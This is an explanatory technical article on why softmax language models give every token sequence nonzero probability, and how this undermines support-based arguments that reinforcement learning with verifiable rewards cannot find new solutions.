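# Defining the support of a language model's distribution when every sequence has nonzero probability

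## Why no token sequence has probability zero

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and software produces an answer by sampling from this distribution. The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes whose probability is above zero, such as the numbers one to six for an ordinary die. Researchers who study how reinforcement learning changes language models disagree about whether a trained model's answers were already "within the support" of the model that training started from. In the usual kind of language model, the function that turns scores into probabilities never returns zero, so every possible answer is in the support, and the phrase has no clear meaning unless someone adds a further rule.

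### Tokens, logits and the softmax

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, put the typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model takes the prompt and whatever it has produced so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

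pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-service example with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so even the token with the negative logit has a probability of about 2%. If its logit were −50, its probability would be roughly one in 10²³, which is still positive. No finite logit can make the probability zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, and so is its quotient by a finite sum. In *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, Martins and Astudillo (2016) counted it as a limitation of softmax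 that its output "always has full support".

### From one token to a whole completion

A completion is the full token sequence that a model produces for a prompt, including any reasoning before the answer. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, times the probability that the text stops there. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, write the stop as a separate end-of-string event:

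p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}) × p(end | y₁ … y_L)

Every finite token sequence has positive probability because its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. For example, using invented numbers, a model given the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" might assign "It" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, then "is" 0.6, "56" 0.9, and the end token 0.5. The completion "It is 56" then has probability 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0054. If the model instead gives "zebra" a probability of one in a billion in the place of "56", and the end token follows with probability 0.01, the completion "It is zebra" has probability 1.2 × 10⁻¹³. It is still possible, and someone sampling from this model would expect to see it about once in eight trillion draws.

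### Exact support is the same set for every such model

Exact support is the set of completions with probability above zero. For a model with finite logits and a plain softmax, that set contains every finite sequence of tokens from the vocabulary. Two such models with the same vocabulary therefore have the same exact support, even if they were trained differently.

Even an untrained model gives every token sequence a nonzero probability. Its weights are random, but its logits are finite, so it has the same exact support as the best trained model with the same vocabulary. The two models differ only in how much probability they give each sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of length 20, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. If an untrained model's logits were all equal, each of those sequences would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. A correct 20-token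 answer to a hard question would be in the exact support, but it would be far too improbable to find by sampling.

The exact support even includes token sequences that could never appear in the training data. Most models tokenize their training text with byte-pair encoding, a deterministic procedure that produces one "canonical" token sequence for each string of characters. GPT-2's tokenizer always encodes "the" as a single token, so the pair "t" + "he" never represents that word in its training data. A softmax model still gives the pair a positive probability. Vieira and colleagues found hundreds of such alternative encodings for the short string "Hello, world", and the number grows exponentially with length. The fact that a sequence is in the exact support is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about it.

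*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) addresses the same difficulty. It narrows down candidate translators by how often their output has probability zero under a model of plausible text. If that model has full support, no output has probability zero, so every candidate passes and the resulting error bound is too loose to be informative. The paper therefore replaces "probability zero" with "probability at most κ", for a chosen κ.

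### RLVR and the dispute over support

The dispute about language models concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Training starts from a base model, which here means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, even if it has already been fine-tuned or distilled (trained on another model's outputs). The current model generates completions for a batch of questions, and an automatic verifier scores each completion 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A weight update then makes completions like the successful ones more probable, and the cycle repeats. Some recipes also penalize moving far from the base model.

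For a mathematics question, the verifier typically compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for a programming task it runs tests. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifier may accept a final answer without checking the reasoning that led to it, so a response can pass even if its reasoning is wrong. A verifier can also reject a correct answer because of its formatting. When Wu, Xuan and colleagues ran a base model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checkable puzzles, it often wrote palindromes with spaces between the letters or fractions in typesetting code, and they had to widen the answer processing so that the verifier would accept them.

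Wu and colleagues also describe both sides of the debate over whether RLVR adds new solutions. Several groups, including Yang Yue's, compared base and trained models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k completions passes the verifier, averaged over questions. The trained models did better when k was 1, but the base models overtook them when k was large. These results suggest that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds few new ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied that the earlier work had relied on subjects such as mathematics, where base models may already have had too much training. On Reasoning Gym tasks where the base model struggled, they found that RLVR brought marked gains, including at large k.

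*The Invisible Leash* is closer to the first side. Its abstract describes RLVR as "constrained by the base model's support", and its theoretical argument relies on a theorem that training cannot reach a completion whose probability under the base model is zero. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that softmax layers give every completion nonzero probability, and their practical analysis replaces zero with a small cutoff, such as 10⁻⁴. Taken literally, then, every finite text the model could emit is within the base model's support. The actual disagreement is about how improbable a completion must be before it can be ignored for a given purpose.

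### Where exact zeros do occur

Most zero probabilities in working systems come from the software around the model, and the simplest case is a mask. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) observes that softmax puts all its probability on one option only in the limit where the other logits tend to minus infinity. A mask sets the logit of a forbidden token to exactly minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero. Developers use masks, for example, to keep output in a required format. Vieira and colleagues impose a constraint of this kind to rule out non-canonical token sequences. They prove that restricting a model to canonical sequences can only bring it closer to the true distribution of text, by an amount that depends on how much probability the model had given to non-canonical ones.

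A length limit also gives some completions probability zero during sampling. Wu and colleagues capped responses at 32,768 tokens, so their procedure could not produce anything longer, whatever probability the model assigned it.

Temperature, one of two common sampling settings, does not create zeros in normal use, but the other does. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the leading tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. In the customer-service example, the chance of denying the request is 0.019 at temperature 1, 0.001 at 0.5 and 0.079 at 2. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) notes that temperature can make a distribution more peaked but never sparse. However, software usually treats a setting of exactly 0 to mean taking the top token every time.

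Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities total at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales the probabilities that remain. With p = 0.95, the customer-service example keeps its top three tokens, which total 0.981, and the probability of denying the request becomes exactly zero. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, so their sampling distribution had zeros that the model's own distribution did not. These zeros affect any support measured from such samples.

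#### Rounding to zero

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a positive number that is small enough rounds to zero, which is called underflow. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) tabulates the limits for the usual number formats. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is 1.40 × 10⁻⁴⁵, whose natural logarithm is about −103.

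Softmax code normally subtracts the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating. This does not change the result, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. The leading token's exponential becomes exp(0) = 1, and every other token's becomes exp(−gap), where the gap is how far its logit is below the largest. In 32-bit arithmetic, this exponential rounds to zero once the gap passes about 103. Some hardware does not use subnormal numbers, the very smallest ones, which need special handling, and on that hardware the limit is about 87. The table converts the logarithms that Blanchard and colleagues give into logit gaps.

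| Number format | Gap at which the exponential vanishes | The same without subnormal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 744 | 708 |
| 32-bit | 103 | 87.3 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit, wide range) | 92.2 | 87.3 |
| fp16 (16-bit, narrow range) | 16.6 | 9.70 |

Blanchard and colleagues explain that this underflow doesn't harm the accuracy of the softmax, because the lost term would have been added to a sum that already contains a 1. But it does turn a positive probability into an exact zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the affected tokens are so improbable that nobody would ever have drawn them. In fp16, however, the limit is a gap of 16.6, which corresponds to odds of about one in 17 million, and a project that generates billions of tokens would encounter events that rare.

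Sampling can also make a token impossible to draw. A simple sampler, like the one Hydari and Iqbal describe, adds up the probabilities in turn and picks the token at which the running total first exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring representable numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Once the running total is in that range, adding a probability below 3 × 10⁻⁸ leaves it unchanged, so the sampler can never pick that token, even though its stored probability is above zero. The effect depends on how the sampler implements this step.

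Computers are more likely to round a positive probability to zero for a whole completion than for a single token, because a completion's probability is the product of many token probabilities. A sequence of 150 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which direct multiplication in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Adding the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead gives about −104, which the same format can store.

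#### Output functions that can return zero

The models in the RLVR dispute end in a softmax, but other functions can do its job. Martins and Astudillo proposed one, sparsemax, that returns the probability vector closest to the logits in ordinary Euclidean distance. In practice it subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and sets anything negative to zero:

pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

with τ chosen so that the results sum to 1. For the logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 the threshold is 1.5, and sparsemax puts all the probability on the first token. Halve the logits, which is what a temperature of 2 does, and the threshold becomes 0.475 and the probabilities 0.775, 0.2, 0.025 and 0. With only two tokens, the lower one gets zero as soon as it trails by 1, against a gap of about 103 before softmax loses it to 32-bit rounding.

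*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) treats softmax and sparsemax as solutions to the same problem, which is to choose the distribution that maximizes the expected logit plus a reward for spreading probability across tokens. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) shows that the two functions differ only in how they measure this spread. Softmax uses Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, whose slope is infinite at p = 0, so every token gets some probability. Sparsemax uses Gini entropy, ½ Σ p(1 − p), whose slope at zero is only ½, so a token with a low enough logit gets probability zero. The same paper introduces entmax, a family of functions that includes both.

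Standard training maximises the probability of the training text. Martins and Astudillo point out that a single zero on a correct label would reduce the probability of the entire training sample to zero, so they had to design a separate loss function for sparsemax, which can assign exact zeros. Softmax avoids this problem because it gives every text that could appear in training some probability before training begins.

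## The proof that reinforcement learning cannot leave the base model's support

In the first edition of their paper, from July 2025, Wu and colleagues offer a proof that RLVR cannot find a correct completion outside the base model's support. The abstract of a version for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, *On the Limits of RLVR*, reads: "We prove that RLVR predominantly preserves the support of the base model." Unlike the abstract, the theorem is absolute. However, no model in the dispute meets its premise, and one step of the proof fails for models that use the same weights for many questions. The attempts to extend the theorem to small positive probabilities rule out very little.

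### The theorem and its corollary

Write q(y) for the probability that the base model gives to a completion y of some prompt, and π(y) for its probability under the model in training. Let C be the set of correct completions, meaning those that the verifier scores 1. Under Theorem 2.2, any correct completion with π(y) above zero must also have had q(y) above zero. The proof goes through the training run one update at a time:

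1. Training starts from the base model, so before the first update π and q are the same distribution.
2. Suppose that after some number of updates a correct completion y* has probability zero.
3. The next update follows the gradient of an average over completions that the current model generates. The model never generates y*, so y* adds nothing to that average and never earns a reward.
4. The probability of y* therefore stays at zero, and the same reasoning covers every later update.

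Corollary 2.3 applies this to repeated sampling. If one completion succeeds with probability p, then k independent completions all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for a single question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

As k grows, pass@k tends to 1 if p is above zero and stays at 0 if p is zero. By the theorem, the trained model's p can be above zero only if the base model's was, so the trained model's limiting pass@k cannot exceed the base model's. Wu and colleagues treat this limit as a ceiling on RLVR and connect it with the experiments in which base models overtake trained ones at large k.

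### What remains when the logits are finite

A softmax with finite logits gives y* a positive probability, so the situation in step 2 never arises. Both models' supports contain every correct completion, and the theorem reduces to C being a subset of C. The same holds for any two softmax models that share a vocabulary, so the theorem cannot establish a limit specific to RLVR.

The corollary is also trivial, because for any question with at least one correct completion, both limits are 1 and the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 1. Even the untrained model that gives a correct 20-token answer a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴ has a limiting pass@k of 1, although it would need about 10⁹⁴ draws to get close.

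Taking k to infinity removes differences that pass@k measures at practical values of k. With 8,192 completions, a success probability of one in 10,000 gives a pass@k of 0.56, and a success probability of one in a million gives 0.008. The corollary allows training to move a question's success probability from either of these values to the other. It therefore can't explain why base models overtake trained models at the numbers of completions researchers can generate.

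Wu and colleagues concede directly after the corollary that softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. They add that a model may gradually give more probability to completions that began with almost none. They call this "empirical support diffusion", which the theorem appears to rule out.

### An update on one question changes the answers to others

The proof has a further problem between steps 3 and 4. Because y* adds nothing to the update, Wu and colleagues infer that the update does not change the probability of y*. This would follow if only a completion's own samples could change its probability. But a language model computes all its probabilities, for all prompts, from one set of weights. An update that rewards one completion changes those weights, which also changes the probabilities of completions the model has never produced.

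A toy model with a single weight w shows the effect. The model answers two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and the logit of both wrong answers is fixed at 0. The right answer has logit w on the first question and w − 9 on the second, so at w = 0 the success probabilities are 0.5 and 0.00012. Training on the first question alone until w reaches 5 raises the first question's success probability to 0.993 and the second's to 0.018, almost 150 times its starting value.

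The proof still fails if the model can assign probabilities of exactly zero. We can see this by replacing the softmax in this toy model with sparsemax, the output function that returns zero for any option whose logit is too low, and giving the right answer to the second question a logit of w − 1.5. At w = 0, this logit is more than 1 below the wrong answer's, so the right answer has probability exactly zero. Training on the first question raises w from 0 to 1, where that question's success probability reaches 1. The logit of the right answer to the second question is then only 0.5 below the wrong answer's, and its probability is 0.25. Ordinary on-policy training (training on the model's own samples) has therefore added a correct completion to the support, which contradicts Theorem 2.2 as written.

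The theorem holds for zero probabilities that no setting of the weights can remove, such as those from a mask that fixes a logit at minus infinity. It also holds for an idealized model with a separate probability for each completion, provided that updates rescale those probabilities. Top-p sampling also gives some tokens zero probability, but an update can bring them back into the sampled set because the sampler recalculates its cut-off from the current probabilities.

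In a real model, w would correspond to something like a skill that several questions need. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar in the latest version of their paper to explain why a trained model newly solves some tasks, such as colouring a graph. These tasks need several operations, each of which the base model can perform some of the time, and rewarding successful combinations may make the operations work together more reliably. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

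### The best distribution under a penalty for change

The objective that Wu and colleagues analyse rewards correct completions and charges for moving away from the base model. For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

E_π[R] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ q)

where R is the verifier's score and E_π[R] is its average over completions drawn from π. KL(π ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over the same completions. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β is an inverse temperature, unrelated to the temperature setting used in sampling. A small β makes change expensive, and a large β makes it cheap.

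Wu and colleagues solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Define a new distribution by reweighting the base model's:

π*(y) = q(y) exp(βR(y)) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives q(y) = π*(y) × Z × exp(−βR(y)). Put this into the divergence, and the objective becomes

(1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*. The reweighted distribution π* is therefore the unique optimum.

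Its exact support is the same as the base model's, because exp(βR) is a positive number and multiplying by it cannot create or remove a zero. In that narrow sense the optimum agrees with Theorem 2.2. But the same formula allows a very large change in how often the model succeeds. With scores of only 0 and 1, every correct completion gets a weight of exp(β) and every incorrect one a weight of 1. If the base model's success probability is p, the new one is

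p′ = p exp(β) / (1 − p + p exp(β))

or, put more simply, reweighting multiplies the odds of success by exp(β). With p = 0.0001 and β = ln 10,000, which is about 9.21, the odds go from one in 9,999 to about even, and the success probability becomes 0.50. A question that the base model fails on 9,999 attempts out of 10,000 becomes one that the trained model solves every other time, and the exact support has not changed at all.

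| β | Penalty weight 1/β | Success probability, starting from 0.0001 | The same, starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.0000027 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| 9.21 | 0.109 | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.997 | 0.77 |

The probabilities of individual completions can change just as much. In the example with β = 9.21, each correct completion becomes about 5,000 times more likely, so one that starts at 10⁻⁶ ends at 0.005. The first edition suggests a cut-off of 10⁻⁴ for effective support, so this completion starts outside the effective support and ends inside it.

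The formula sets no lower limit on the starting probability either. The correct answer, starting at 10⁻⁹⁴, would reach a probability of about one half at β = 216. Nobody could train an untrained model to do this, because it would never produce the answer. The optimum is where training would end if it could account for every possible completion, so we can't use it to predict which completions a real run will find.

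#### The limit with no penalty

Wu and colleagues also let β grow without limit, which they use as a model of the RLVR recipes that drop the penalty altogether. The incorrect completions then lose all their probability. The correct ones keep their relative proportions:

π(y) = q(y) / q(C) for correct y, and 0 otherwise

where q(C) is the base model's success probability. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that even training without a penalty remains anchored to the base model. It does preserve the ratios between correct completions. But it also takes the success probability to 1 on every question that has a correct completion, so it can hardly serve as a ceiling on performance.

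The anchoring to the base model's proportions holds as the penalty approaches zero, but not when the penalty is exactly zero. Any distribution that puts all its probability on correct completions then earns the maximum reward, including one that always returns the same answer word for word. Which of these distributions a run without a penalty reaches depends on the training procedure.

### Theorem 2.5 and the attempt at a finite bound

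Wu and colleagues also try to bound the probability of completions that start out very improbable but not impossible. Theorem 2.5 concerns a correct completion to which the base model gives a probability of at most τ. Suppose that the model in training has so far moved from the base model by a divergence of at most δ. One more update then produces a mixture of two distributions. The first, with weight 1 − γ, is the current model's distribution reweighted by exp(βR) as above. The second, with weight γ, is an arbitrary distribution for exploring new completions. After this update, the completion's probability is at most

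γ + (1 − γ) × exp(β) × (τ + √(2δ))

The exploration part can contribute at most γ, and reweighting can multiply a probability by at most exp(β). The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far apart two distributions can be when their divergence is small. By this inequality, no completion's probability differs from its value under the base model by more than √(2δ).

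The inequality is valid, but it rules out little. With no exploration (γ = 0), β = 1, τ = 0.0001 and a divergence of at most δ = 0.01, which is a tight limit, the bound is 2.718 × (0.0001 + 0.1414), or about 0.38. The theorem therefore allows a completion that the base model would produce once in 10,000 attempts to appear in more than a third of the trained model's responses. The starting probability barely affects the bound, which is still about 0.38 when τ is zero. With β = 2, the bound rises above 1 and excludes nothing. For the theorem to guarantee that the completion's probability stays below 0.001 with β = 1 and τ = 0.0001, the divergence would have to be at most about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸.

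Part of the problem is that Pinsker's inequality is very loose for rare events. We can get a sharper bound by treating the completion as one outcome and everything else as the other. The divergence between the two models on these two outcomes cannot exceed δ, and the largest probability that satisfies this limit is 0.0038 instead of 0.1415. The next table shows the result of applying one reweighting with β = 1 to both versions, again for a completion with a starting probability of 0.0001.

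| Limit on divergence, δ | Bound from Theorem 2.5 | Bound from the two-outcome calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.039 | 0.00074 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0041 | 0.00031 |

The sharper figures limit what a single update can achieve, but all are still above 0.0001. Reweighting alone, with β = 1, can almost triple a small probability. A completion at the cut-off can therefore cross it, so this kind of argument cannot rule out growth in the set of completions above the cut-off.

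Theorem 2.5 also covers only one update, but training makes many. Ten successive reweightings with β = 1 have the same effect as one with β = 10, which raises a success probability of 0.0001 to 0.69. A small limit on divergence over the whole run would prevent this, since raising a success probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 requires a divergence of at least 3.9. Wu and colleagues justify a small δ by saying that RLVR algorithms typically impose strong penalties on divergence. But a penalty discourages divergence without capping it, and they cite several recipes that use no penalty. ProRL, the recipe they chose for their own experiments, periodically resets the reference model from which it measures divergence, so after a reset the penalty no longer measures the distance from the original base model.

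Even a tight bound of this form would apply to one completion at a time. A question's success probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the completions that pass, so many small increases can add up to a large one.

#### A replacement in a later edition

A later edition replaces Theorem 2.5 with a different finite argument. In it, Wu and colleagues assume that ε, the cut-off for effective support, is so low that training never samples a completion with probability below it. Rewards for correct answers then cannot directly raise such a completion's probability, but penalties for wrong answers can still raise it indirectly, because lowering the probability of a wrong token frees probability for other tokens. They calculate that one such update multiplies the probability of any other token by at most exp(2η), where η is the step size. Over K updates, the probability of a completion of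 T tokens therefore grows by a factor of at most exp(2ηTK).

They then let ε tend to zero while T and K stay fixed, so that ε × exp(2ηTK) also tends to zero, and conclude that the effective support cannot grow. But in any application ε is a fixed number. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, a completion of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 updates (invented figures, and modest ones for a reasoning model), exp(2ηTK) is exp(20), or about 485 million. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the bound is far above 1. Letting ε tend to zero avoids this problem only by returning to exact support, where the result was already empty. The calculation also assumes that the logits at each position can change independently, so it omits the effect of shared weights.

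### The practical version of the claim

Even though these proofs fail, RLVR may still be unable to reach some answers. Wu and colleagues defend a practical reading of their theorem, in which many completions are so improbable that they are "effectively invisible to the training algorithm under finite sampling". They are surely right about the most improbable completions. In the February 2026 edition, they remark that RLVR seems unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in just any model, and give GPT-2, from 2019, as an example.

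This version of the claim, however, depends on how many completions training samples, how improbable the correct ones are, and how much improvement on easier questions carries over to harder ones. A theorem about probability zero includes none of these quantities, so it can't settle where the practical limit lies.

Some firmer theory exists for a related kind of training, reinforcement learning without reference answers. In many of these methods, the reward comes from the model itself, for example from its confidence or from a majority vote among its responses. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that all methods that use such rewards converge towards sharpening the model's initial distribution. This helps when the model's initial preferences are mostly correct and fails badly when they are not.

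The reweighting formula shows why. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.3, the right answer with probability 0.2, and various less common answers otherwise. If the reward goes to the most common answer, reweighting with β = 9.21 raises the wrong answer's probability to more than 0.999 and lowers the right answer's to about 0.00007. With a verifier that knows the right answer, the same β raises the right answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9996. Only the reward differs between the two cases; the base distribution and exact support are the same. He and colleagues report preliminary evidence that methods with an external check, such as those used on problems whose solutions are easier to verify than to find, may avoid the ceiling. Their results therefore support a limit on training that rewards a model's existing preferences, but they do not carry over to RLVR with a reliable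 verifier.

### The latest edition reverses the theoretical argument

By February 2026 the paper had a new title, *The Invisible Leash? Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin*, and the main text had become an empirical study with the theory in an appendix. In the latest version, Wu and colleagues replace the support theorem with two results about ideal reweighting, Proposition F.1 and Corollary F.2, that favor the opposite conclusion. They prove that under the ideal update, pass@k cannot fall and the set of questions a model can solve within a given budget cannot shrink.

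Both follow from the formula for p′. Reweighting multiplies the odds of success by exp(β), which is at least 1, so no question's success probability goes down. Since p′ is at least p, 1 − (1 − p′)ᵏ is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for every k. A question that was above some cut-off therefore stays above it, and others may rise above it. No correct completion loses probability either, because each is multiplied by exp(β)/Z, and Z is an average of weights that are never larger than exp(β). The ideal update therefore takes probability only from incorrect completions.

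In the first edition's proof of Theorem 2.8, Wu and colleagues contradicted this by arguing that reweighting could make rare correct completions even less likely, which might lower the total probability of success. Their formula for the reweighted distribution rules this out. They also wrongly claimed in the theorem that reweighting always lowers entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose a base model puts 0.9 on one wrong completion and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among 100 correct ones. Removing the wrong completion leaves 100 equally likely answers, and the entropy rises from 0.79 to 4.6. The latest edition also has a counterexample on entropy.

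In experiments, however, trained models do lose questions. Wu and colleagues report that losses exceed gains in every model-level total they computed. Ideal reweighting cannot produce any real loss, so apart from sampling chance, the shrinkage must come from differences between actual and ideal training.

Unlike the ideal update, actual training works from a limited number of sampled completions, so a correct completion that is not sampled can lose probability to those that are. The ideal update also adjusts each prompt's distribution separately, which is impossible in a real model because prompts share weights. In the toy model with one weight, this sharing can cause a loss as easily as a gain. If a third question's right answer has logit 3 − 2w, against 0 for the wrong one, success on that question falls from 0.95 to 0.0009 as training on the first question moves w from 0 to 5. A run without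 a penalty can also settle on a few correct completions and abandon the rest, and the reward does not discourage this.

Which of these matters most is an open question. Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes and note that finding the component responsible for expansion or shrinkage would require changing one component at a time.

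## What the threshold is applied to: tokens, sequences, answers or questions

A threshold ε can be applied to the probability of one token, a whole completion, a final answer, or solving a question at all. The result can differ in each case, even with the same model and the same ε. In successive editions, *The Invisible Leash* by Wu and colleagues has applied the threshold to completions (July 2025), answers (February 2026) and questions (the latest edition).

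### Tokens

Sampling software already applies thresholds to single tokens. At each step, a truncation rule divides the vocabulary into tokens that the sampler may draw and tokens that it may not, so the rule defines a support for that step. Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, write three common rules as tests that a token v passes or fails:

| Rule | Token v survives if |
|---|---|
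| Top-k | it ranks among the k most probable tokens |
| Top-p | it belongs to the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities total at least p |
| Min-p | P(v) ≥ m × P(most probable token) |

In the customer-service example, the four tokens have probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Top-k with k = 2 keeps two of them. Min-p with m = 0.1 has a cutoff of 0.064 and keeps three, and with m = 0.01 it keeps all four. Ji and colleagues treat such rules as hard constraints on the decoder.

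None of these rules is equivalent to a fixed ε. Top-p at 0.95 excludes a token with a probability of 0.03 if the leading token has a probability of 0.96, but it keeps 950 of 1,000 equally likely tokens, each with a probability of 0.001.

#### Zeros in the published measurements

In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, top-p 0.95 set some token probabilities to exactly zero, which can make a slight change in a model look like a new ability. Sampling software usually applies the temperature first, and a temperature below 1 makes the truncation harsher. Suppose a model gives the only two plausible tokens at a step probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to 0.954 and 0.046. The first token now reaches the 0.95 threshold alone, so top-p sets the other's probability to zero. At these settings, the less likely of two tokens needs a probability of about 0.146 before scaling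 to be kept.

If every correct solution to a question depends on that second token, the model fails however many completions it generates. If training then raises the token's probability from 0.14 to 0.15, the sampler keeps both tokens and picks the second about 5% of the time. The model would seem to have gained a new capability, although its own distribution has hardly changed. If the probability fell from 0.15 to 0.14 instead, the model would seem to have lost a capability.

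A completion is reachable under truncation only if truncation keeps every one of its tokens. Awad and colleagues tested whether several open models could produce 100 moderately rare English words. They found ten passages containing each word in books published before 1919 and gave the models the text leading up to it. At temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, a significant fraction of the words were unreachable in all ten passages for most of the models. Many words were still unreachable at top-p 0.99. Some default settings are stricter than either. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, comes with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20.

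The missing words show why per-step support is a poor test of whether a particular text is within a model's reach. They don't show that the model lacks the ideas, because it may be able to use a synonym. Suppose each token of a 10,000-token human-written solution had an independent 99.9% chance of passing the threshold. The whole solution would pass with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, even if the model could easily solve the same problem in its own words.

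#### How often training promotes an improbable token

Token-level thresholds are more useful for comparing two models at the same point in a text. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in this way with two models that other groups had trained from it with RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the base model, and the other with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe.

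They had the trained model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. At every token, they fed the text so far to both models and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions. This divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of about 0.69. The two distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL.

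Meng and colleagues then looked only at the positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, and measured how probable the trained model's top token had been under the base model. About 5% of these tokens had a base probability below 0.01 under DAPO, and almost none did under SimpleRL. The top token was among the base model's three most probable tokens in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. They conclude that RLVR mostly selects among plausible tokens and seldom promotes improbable ones, but add that the rare promotions may still matter for performance.

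That caution matters because small probabilities multiply. In another experiment, Meng and colleagues let the base model write and, wherever it disagreed strongly with the DAPO model, replaced its token with one drawn from the DAPO model. Replacing about 280 tokens per response, or 7.8% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. If a response had 280 high-divergence positions and the trained model took its top token at each, a 5% rate would mean 14 tokens with a base probability below 0.01. Those 14 alone would reduce the response's probability under the base model by a factor of more than 10²⁸.

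Tokens that all look ordinary can have the same effect. Reproducing the SimpleRL model's accuracy required changing about 38 tokens. If the base model had chosen each of them with probability one half, it would have made all 38 choices about once in 275 billion attempts. The base model doesn't need exactly those 38 tokens to succeed, since it succeeds in 8% of attempts without help. But showing that every token was plausible doesn't show that the whole solution was plausible.

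#### Keeping several candidates alive

Instead of measuring support after training, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, try to preserve it during training. Their criterion is that the model should keep a non-negligible probability on each of its top N candidates for the next token. They motivate it with a formula for the expected number of different next tokens when K completions pass through the same point:

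Σᵥ [1 − (1 − pᵥ)ᴷ]

Each term is the chance that token v appears at least once. In the customer-service example, eight draws give 2.7 different tokens on average. If training concentrates the distribution to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the average falls to 1.2.

Peng and colleagues prove that, for any fixed K, this number falls to 1 as the top token's probability approaches 1. The other tokens can still be drawn. With 1,024 draws from the concentrated distribution, the expected number is 4.0, so all four tokens almost certainly appear. Whether a token belongs to the support therefore depends on K as well as on its probability.

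They track the average log-probability of the candidates at each rank during training and find that GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, increasingly favours the top candidate over the others. Penalties for wrong answers can add to this, because the probability taken from one token goes to the rest, and the most likely of them receives the largest share. Their remedy, CaSP, spreads part of each reward across the top N candidates and penalizes the top candidate more heavily when it leads to a wrong answer.

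A small example shows why the choice of tokens matters. Peng and colleagues built a decision tree with three steps, four options at each step and six correct sequences. GRPO converged to one of the six. GRPO with an entropy bonus, which rewards any spread of probability, kept all six but also gave probability to dead ends, and its accuracy was 0.48. CaSP kept all six with an accuracy of 1.00. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report that CaSP improved on the base model by 17.6% in pass@1 and 4.1% in pass@256.

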